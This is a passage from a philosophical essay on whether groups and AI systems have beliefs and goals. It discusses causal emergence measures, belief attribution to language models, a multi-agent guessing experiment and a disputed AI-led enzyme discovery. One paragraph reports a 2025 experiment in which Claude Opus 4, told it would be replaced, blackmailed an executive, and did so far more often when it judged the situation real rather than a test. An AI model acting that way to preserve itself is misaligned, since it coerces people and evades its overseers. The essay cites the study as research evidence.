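To make the comparison fair, we can use the same interventions in both models. Hoel defines an intervention on a group of states as an average of interventions on its members. Putting Ann's faction in office half the time therefore means making Ann, Bob and Cat president 1/6 of the time each, and Dan half the time. The uncertainty about next year's president is then 1.79 bits. Knowing who is president now reduces this to 0.79 bits on average, so the detailed model also scores 1 bit.

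| How often each person becomes president (Ann, Bob, Cat, Dan) | Detailed model | Two-state model |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two models score the same in each row. Hoel gets a difference by comparing the detailed model in the first row with the two-state model in the second. Aaronson points out that a detailed description can never be less informative than a coarser one if the interventions are the same, because anyone who knows who is president can work out which faction is in office.

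Hoel rejects this demand in *a primer on causal emergence*. If we had to weight the states of a light switch by the number of microscopic arrangements that realise each, he says, we would have to count atoms to find out how strongly the switch affects the bulb. He is right that experimenters normally try the switch up and down equally often instead. But if we run a different experiment for each model, a higher score may be due to the experiment and not to anything extra in the group.

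*Causal Emergence* (2022) objects that Hoel's averaging can make interventions ambiguous. Suppose Ann, unlike Bob and Cat in her faction, sometimes hands the presidency to Dan. The effect of putting the faction in office then depends on which member becomes president, and averaging hides this. If we could intervene on each of the three, Beckers and Halpern's definition would not let us group them together.

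### Dividing by the number of states

The choice of interventions may matter less for other measures. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports that overall effective information is indeed no higher for the simpler model when states are weighted by how often they actually occur, but that other measures of causal strength are still higher for simpler models with that weighting. The published version, *Consilience in Causation*, covers more than a dozen measures from different fields.

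One reason is that simpler models describe simpler effects. Ann's being president guarantees that her faction stays in office, and so does the simpler fact that her faction is in office now. Ann's being president looks like a weak cause only because we have paired it with a more detailed effect, Bob's succeeding her, which has only a one-in-three chance of happening.

Hoel has since revised the theory. In *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), he no longer relies on effective information, and he lists the need for equally frequent interventions among that measure's problems. One version of his new measure divides the information that the present state gives about the next one by the most that a model with that number of states could carry. A four-state model can carry up to 2 bits, so the detailed model of the club scores 0.81/2 ≈ 0.41, while the two-state model scores 1/1 = 1.

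The two-state model keeps this advantage under the critics' change of interventions. With Dan in office half the time, the detailed model scores 1/2 = 0.5 and the two-state model still scores 1. Both models carry 1 bit of information about the next state, but the new measure divides by the size of the model, so the more compact model scores higher. The two-state model is smaller because it doesn't distinguish between three people whose differences don't affect what happens next.

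Hoel would say that it also reveals causes. A thermostat would have shown the same temperature if the air molecules had been arranged differently, so he thinks their exact arrangement is a poor answer to what caused the reading. This is close to List and Menzies's idea that causes make a difference. In the preprint *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), he adds that higher levels can contribute causally even if they are fully reducible, and he no longer holds that they exclude the lower level as a cause.

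Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, draws a weaker conclusion from the original theory. He argues that effective information shows which description is most useful, but not that the higher level has any new causal power. His reason is that whenever we intervene on a group we also intervene on its members, and someone who could keep track of all of them could make the same predictions. But he adds that the patterns effective information identifies can be objective, since whether a description is more efficient does not depend on what anyone thinks.

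Effective information would be hard to calculate for a real company. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that the calculation requires knowing both how the system works in detail and how to group its states, which researchers rarely do. Nobody has a table of the probabilities that a company will go from any one arrangement of its employees, contracts and records to any other.

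### Can a measurement answer the charge of surplus?

These methods can show that a group model is accurate and compact. But causal abstraction measures accuracy by agreement with a detailed model of the members, so the group model can at best match the detailed model's accuracy. The detailed model also remains available as an explanation, because any model is trivially an abstraction of itself, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes about neural networks. Rupert could therefore accept a perfect score for a model of Microsoft as one agent and still say that the employees explain everything Microsoft does.

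A good score is more useful to redundant realists, because it gives them a precise way to say which groups have goals. It would also help List, because it could show that a theory of firms succeeds for reasons connected with how firms actually work.

The methods can also count against particular claims about groups. Researchers could give a real tenure committee stronger evidence of a candidate's research and see whether it becomes more willing to endorse that research, as a single rational agent would. A committee whose members vote strategically, like Moen's, would fail this test.

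An experiment of this kind could also test for group beliefs. The simulation and the actor-critic example don't, because in both the group responds correctly to its actual circumstances, so the model needs to give it only a goal, not a belief that could be false. An experimenter could change what a company's departments report without changing the facts, and see whether the company then acts as a single agent with the same mistaken belief would. To answer Rupert, the experimenter would also have to show that a model that gives the company this false belief predicts its behaviour better than an equally compact model of who read which report and what they did about it.

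## Do AI systems have attitudes that do explanatory work of their own?

Engineers often explain a language model's behavior by attributing beliefs and goals to it, much as economists do with firms. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers turn it into an *agent* by connecting it to tools and giving it a task.

Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's records and leaves one file alone. An engineer may say that the agent believed the file was damaged. The rival explanation describes the underlying model's *weights*, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, and its *circuits*, groups of internal units that work together. This explanation doesn't involve beliefs, so it belongs to a different domain, just as neuroscience and psychology are different domains. Rupert's within-domain razor removes surplus beliefs from a system whose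 behaviour other beliefs already explain. Here there are no other beliefs, and the question is whether to recognise any in the model at all.

Suppose several agents tidy the records together, and the engineer says the team believed the file was damaged. The rival explanation may be that one agent believed this and told the others. If single agents have beliefs, the razor applies to the team's belief as it does to Microsoft's. But someone who denies that single models have beliefs can't use the razor against a team of them, because the team is then more like an ant colony. They have to argue instead that nothing about the team represents anything.

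### What would show that a model believes something?

Rupert defends human psychology partly by appealing to each person's first-hand evidence of having thoughts. A model's reports about itself are much weaker evidence, because it learned to talk about beliefs from text that people wrote. The case for attributing beliefs to a model therefore has to rest on whether they help explain what it does.

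A belief we ascribe to an agent should predict its behaviour in situations other than the ones that led us to ascribe it. An agent that believes a file is damaged should look for a backup when someone needs the contents, and should warn a colleague who is about to copy the file. It should do both however we word the request. If researchers find and change the internal state that carries the belief, the agent's behaviour should change to match.

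Tom Everitt and colleagues tested something similar for goals in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They asked how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal someone gives it. They measured the abilities on separate subtasks, estimated how well a model with those abilities could do on a whole task, and compared the estimate with the model's actual performance. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower of blocks, with these invented figures. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 60 centimetres, the model's skill at measuring and stacking would allow 90, and it reaches 75. Its score is then (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5.

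Experimenters gave goals to models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and scored how hard the models pursued them. Most models did not use their abilities fully, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, so a model's score on one task helps to predict its behaviour on another. But because the experimenters supplied the goals, the scores do not measure whether the models have goals of their own.

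An experiment in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, bears on belief. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 control of an invented company's email account and told it to consider whether the situation was real or a test. The model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it concluded that it was being tested.

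We would expect this if the model's belief about its situation guided its behaviour. However, something else inside the model might have produced both the remark about a test and the restraint. To rule that out, researchers have to intervene on the model itself.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for a simpler case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they replaced the internal features that represented Texas with features that represented California, the model answered "Sacramento", as predicted. So the model had used an intermediate step about Texas to reach its original answer.

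If a model believed that Dallas is in California, that belief should affect what it says about the city's location, governor and time zone, and which flights it books for someone who wants to avoid California. The more of these effects a single change to a state inside the model produces, the stronger the case for calling that state a belief. Researchers also have to keep their method of reading the states simple, because Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough method can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

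In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a larger project of this kind. He wants researchers to interpret AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes towards a proposition, such as believing or desiring that it is hot outside. His central challenge is *thought logging*, building a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes as they change.

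Present methods do not achieve this. Many of them find concepts, like the features for Texas, but not propositions or the model's attitudes towards them. A model may represent a damaged file because it believes there is one, fears there is one, or is writing a story about one. A complete log would have to distinguish these cases. It would also give realists about a single model a way to identify its attitudes without relying on its behaviour alone, which realists about Microsoft lack.

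### Are language model agents too inconsistent?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that there are stable attitudes to log. They argue that before we credit something with plans or intentions, we must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, recognise it as the same thing later, and describe it without contradiction. They think language model agents struggle to meet these conditions, for four reasons:

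- The underlying model is stateless. It keeps no record of one exchange when it begins the next, unless someone puts the record back into its input.
- It chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get contradictory answers.
- Small changes in wording can lead to very different behaviour.
- It deals with the world only through text, so a misleading description can change what it takes its surroundings to be.

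Giving an agent a history of earlier exchanges makes it more consistent. But Perrier and Bennett argue that its apparent persistence then depends on how someone selected and summarised that history, and is not a property of the model.

This shows at most that the attitudes belong to the model together with its notes. Otto needs his notebook to find the museum, but Clark and Chalmers think he still has a belief about where it is. Randomness is not a serious obstacle either. Suppose an agent avoids a file in 95 of 100 runs when warned that the file is damaged, and in three of 100 runs without the warning. A belief that the file is damaged then explains most of the agent's behavior, even though chance plays some part.

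Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem for the claim that AI agents have beliefs. Suppose an agent avoids a file when a warning describes it as "corrupted" but opens it when the warning says "unreadable". A list of trigger words would then predict the agent's behaviour better than attributing a belief to it would. How often this happens has to be measured, and Perrier and Bennett recommend measuring agents' consistency before, during and after use. The evidence they rely on is about models that are now several generations old.

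They also help their opponents by saying that we cannot reliably identify agentic behaviour in a model's internal activations and can recognise it only in the outputs of the whole system. If so, a description of agents' circuits does not naturally capture some patterns in what the agents do. Rupert relies on patterns like these when he defends human psychology against neuroscience.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

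Developers often set many AI agents to work on one task. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), when a team of models outperforms a single model, researchers often claim that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. The paper cites a study by Christoph Riedl, who also led the large analysis of collective intelligence in human groups, as an example of a proper test of such a claim.

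In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a guessing game. Each agent named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know how many others there were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

The game is hard for agents that all think alike. If the target is 253 and all ten agents always name the same number as each other, their total is a multiple of ten, so they can reach 250 or 260 but never 253. Some have to change their guesses while others keep theirs. In preliminary runs with groups of three to 15, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

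The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three sets of instructions, with 200 groups for each. The plain version explained only the game. The persona version also gave each agent a name, an occupation and a personality. The third version added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl's main measure concerns the group's error, *V*, which is the difference between the total and the target. It asks whether the present error predicts the next one better than the agents' individual guesses do:

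*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess in round *t*, and *I* is the information, in bits, that one quantity gives about another. *S* is the information the group's error gives minus the sum of the information each agent's guess gives on its own. If *S* is positive, the group's error carries *synergy*, information that no single guess provides.

To check that a positive result was not due to chance, Riedl compared the real data with shuffled versions. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another kept each agent's sequence of guesses but shifted it in time, so that the agents no longer responded to the same round.

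Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and whether the third agent adds anything to the best pair. The table gives *p*-values, and a small one means chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

| Instructions | Does the group's error beat single guesses? | Do three agents predict the next error? | Does the third agent add to the best pair? |
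|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | yes (1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶) | no (0.97) | slightly (0.026) |
| Persona | yes (6.6 × 10⁻⁷) | no (0.85) | no |
| Persona, and think about others | yes (0.02) | yes (3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) | no |

Riedl concludes that instructions can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group. The agents told to think about the others also settled into more distinct roles. Three other large models gave similar results, while a small one, Llama 8B, mostly kept overshooting in one direction and then the other.

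The results support group minds less than this conclusion suggests. When the groups were tested one at a time, only about 3.5% had a p-value below 0.05 on the main measure, fewer than the 5% or so expected by chance. The overall result is significant because many groups show a weak effect in the same direction, so the experiment does not identify particular groups as clearly unified. The evidence for synergy was also strongest under the plain instructions, where the agents were least coordinated. Under the third set of instructions the agents did coordinate, but pairs of agents accounted for all of the coordination.

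Coordination did not clearly help either. The success rate did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Synergy predicted success only in combination with redundancy, the overlap in what the agents' guesses reveal. An indirect benefit of thinking about others was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.053). Riedl did not try to show that a team does better at this game than a single agent.

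A more basic limit is that *S* cannot show that a group's state predicts anything its members' states together do not. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a coin, and the group's state is whether their choices match. If the group always stays in the same state, its present state gives one bit of information about the next. Either choice alone gives none, so *S* is 1. Yet anyone who knows both choices can work out the group's state and make the same prediction. Likewise, the ten guesses together determine the group's error exactly. Synergy therefore refutes explanations that take members one by one, but not individualist explanations, which already include how members combine and interact.

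Riedl explains the third condition in this way. Each agent uses the feedback they all receive to anticipate the others, which turns small differences between personas into stable roles. Wegner's couples did something similar when each partner studied what the other would probably neglect. If the agents have expectations about one another, then by the razor we need not attribute a further expectation to the team. If they have none, the team still has structure, but Riedl warns against treating that structure as evidence of sophisticated cognition, because synergy also arises in very simple systems.

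### Who found the enzyme?

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic's scientists wrote one research brief asking for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. In each task, one agent planned and did the work while a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

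During a side investigation, an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

"The team discovered it" is a fair summary, but the longer account explains more because it includes which session noticed the repeats, what it was reading at the time, and why its report reached a person. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, also attribute the noticing to particular internal signals in the model that respond to repeated DNA. This circuit-level explanation competes with "the agent saw a pattern" only in the way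 that neuroscience competes with psychology.

A realist could answer that the session hardly mattered, because some other agent would have found the same thing. Jackson and Pettit make the same argument about the molecule that cracks the flask. Researchers can test this with AI, though not with companies, by running the whole search again. If the enzyme system turned up in nine searches out of ten, through different sessions, the organisation of the search would explain the find better than any one session does. If it turned up only once in ten, that one session would have made the difference. Even nine out of ten would show a robust capacity to find such things, not a belief held by the team.

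The record of the search also bears on List and Pettit's claim that facts about groups are not "readily" restated as facts about members. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, argue that collectives of language model agents are unusually easy to interpret. The agents communicate in ordinary language, so researchers can read their messages and ask them about what they wrote, whereas a company keeps no such record of its employees' thoughts.

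But the record of the enzyme search contains 215.6 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. If all of it were ordinary English, a person would need more than 10,000 hours to read it. The reasons agents give can also be misleading. One of Riedl's agents justified its guess by citing experience of corralling cattle that only its persona had, not the model.

### How much did people guide the search?

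The rival explanation has so far been about the agents, but people also took part, and they certainly have beliefs and intentions. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Others disputed this within days, and Hunt (2026) covered the dispute for CNN in October in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

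Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) recounts what scientists told CNN. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who used Claude while completing a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took it, but thinks it more plausible that the search relied on considerably more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that systems like Claude do "grunt work" well if specialists direct them, and pointed out that senior molecular biologists make up four of the paper's six authors. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because an agent had taken a broad direction and used its own judgment about what mattered in the data.

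According to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), Mestre also wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude, which Anthropic denies. The article also relays a biologist's widely shared post arguing that spotting an odd cluster of repeats is often easy and that the real discovery is working out its function. MIT Technology Review judged that the agents had helped with grunt work but had not made a discovery.

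Some of these objections don't bear on whether the agents had attitudes. A person who rediscovers a known result has still found it, and a research assistant who does grunt work still has beliefs about the work. Human direction does matter, because the scientists' attitudes might leave less for the agents' attitudes to explain.

The scientists' attitudes explain some parts of this finding better than others. Their interest in reverse transcriptases explains why the agents were searching near those enzymes, and their judgment explains why this report, out of 19, led to laboratory tests. Neither explains why an agent stopped at that stretch of DNA and counted the repeats. If Anthropic's account is right, no scientist on its team had told the agents to look for them. If the brief had hinted at such repeats, the scientists' beliefs would explain much more. Publishing the brief and the full session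 records would help show whether it did, but not whether the model had picked up relevant knowledge in training.

Credit for the find therefore goes to the people who framed the search and chose among the results, the agent that noticed the pattern, and the procedure that connected them. Attributing a belief or intention to the whole team as well would not explain any additional step.

### Is specialisation still an objection?

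In 2019, Rupert compared courts and basketball teams to AI systems, each of which, he said, did only one thing. This described Deep Blue reasonably well, but it no longer fits the leading models. GPT-4.1 can play Riedl's guessing game and write software. Yoon and colleagues describe language models that write and run code, operate databases and plan chemical syntheses. They also used a general-purpose model to read viral DNA.

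Rupert's flexibility condition therefore no longer counts against AI as such, since a single model now meets it far better than the US Supreme Court does. His doubts about the Court remain because they rest on what the Court does, not on the comparison with computers.

He required integration as well as flexibility, but his measure of integration is hard to apply to a language model. If we treat the layers of a typical model as its parts, all of them contribute to every word it produces. Every conditional probability is then one, so there is no gap between high and low values to mark off a cognitive system. Researchers would have to use finer parts, such as Lindsey's features. Some of these would probably contribute to many kinds of task, while others, such as the signals that respond to repeated DNA, might contribute to only one, like the corkscrew that helps only with bottles.

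Teams of models gain less from this breadth. The Claude agents could have taken on a different brief the next day, but so could any one of them, given more time. The team's flexibility came from its members, as a company's might if every employee could do every job. The search did change direction when it led to the repeats, the sort of flexibility Hutchins observed in the navigation team, but it did so because a single agent looked at something outside the plan.
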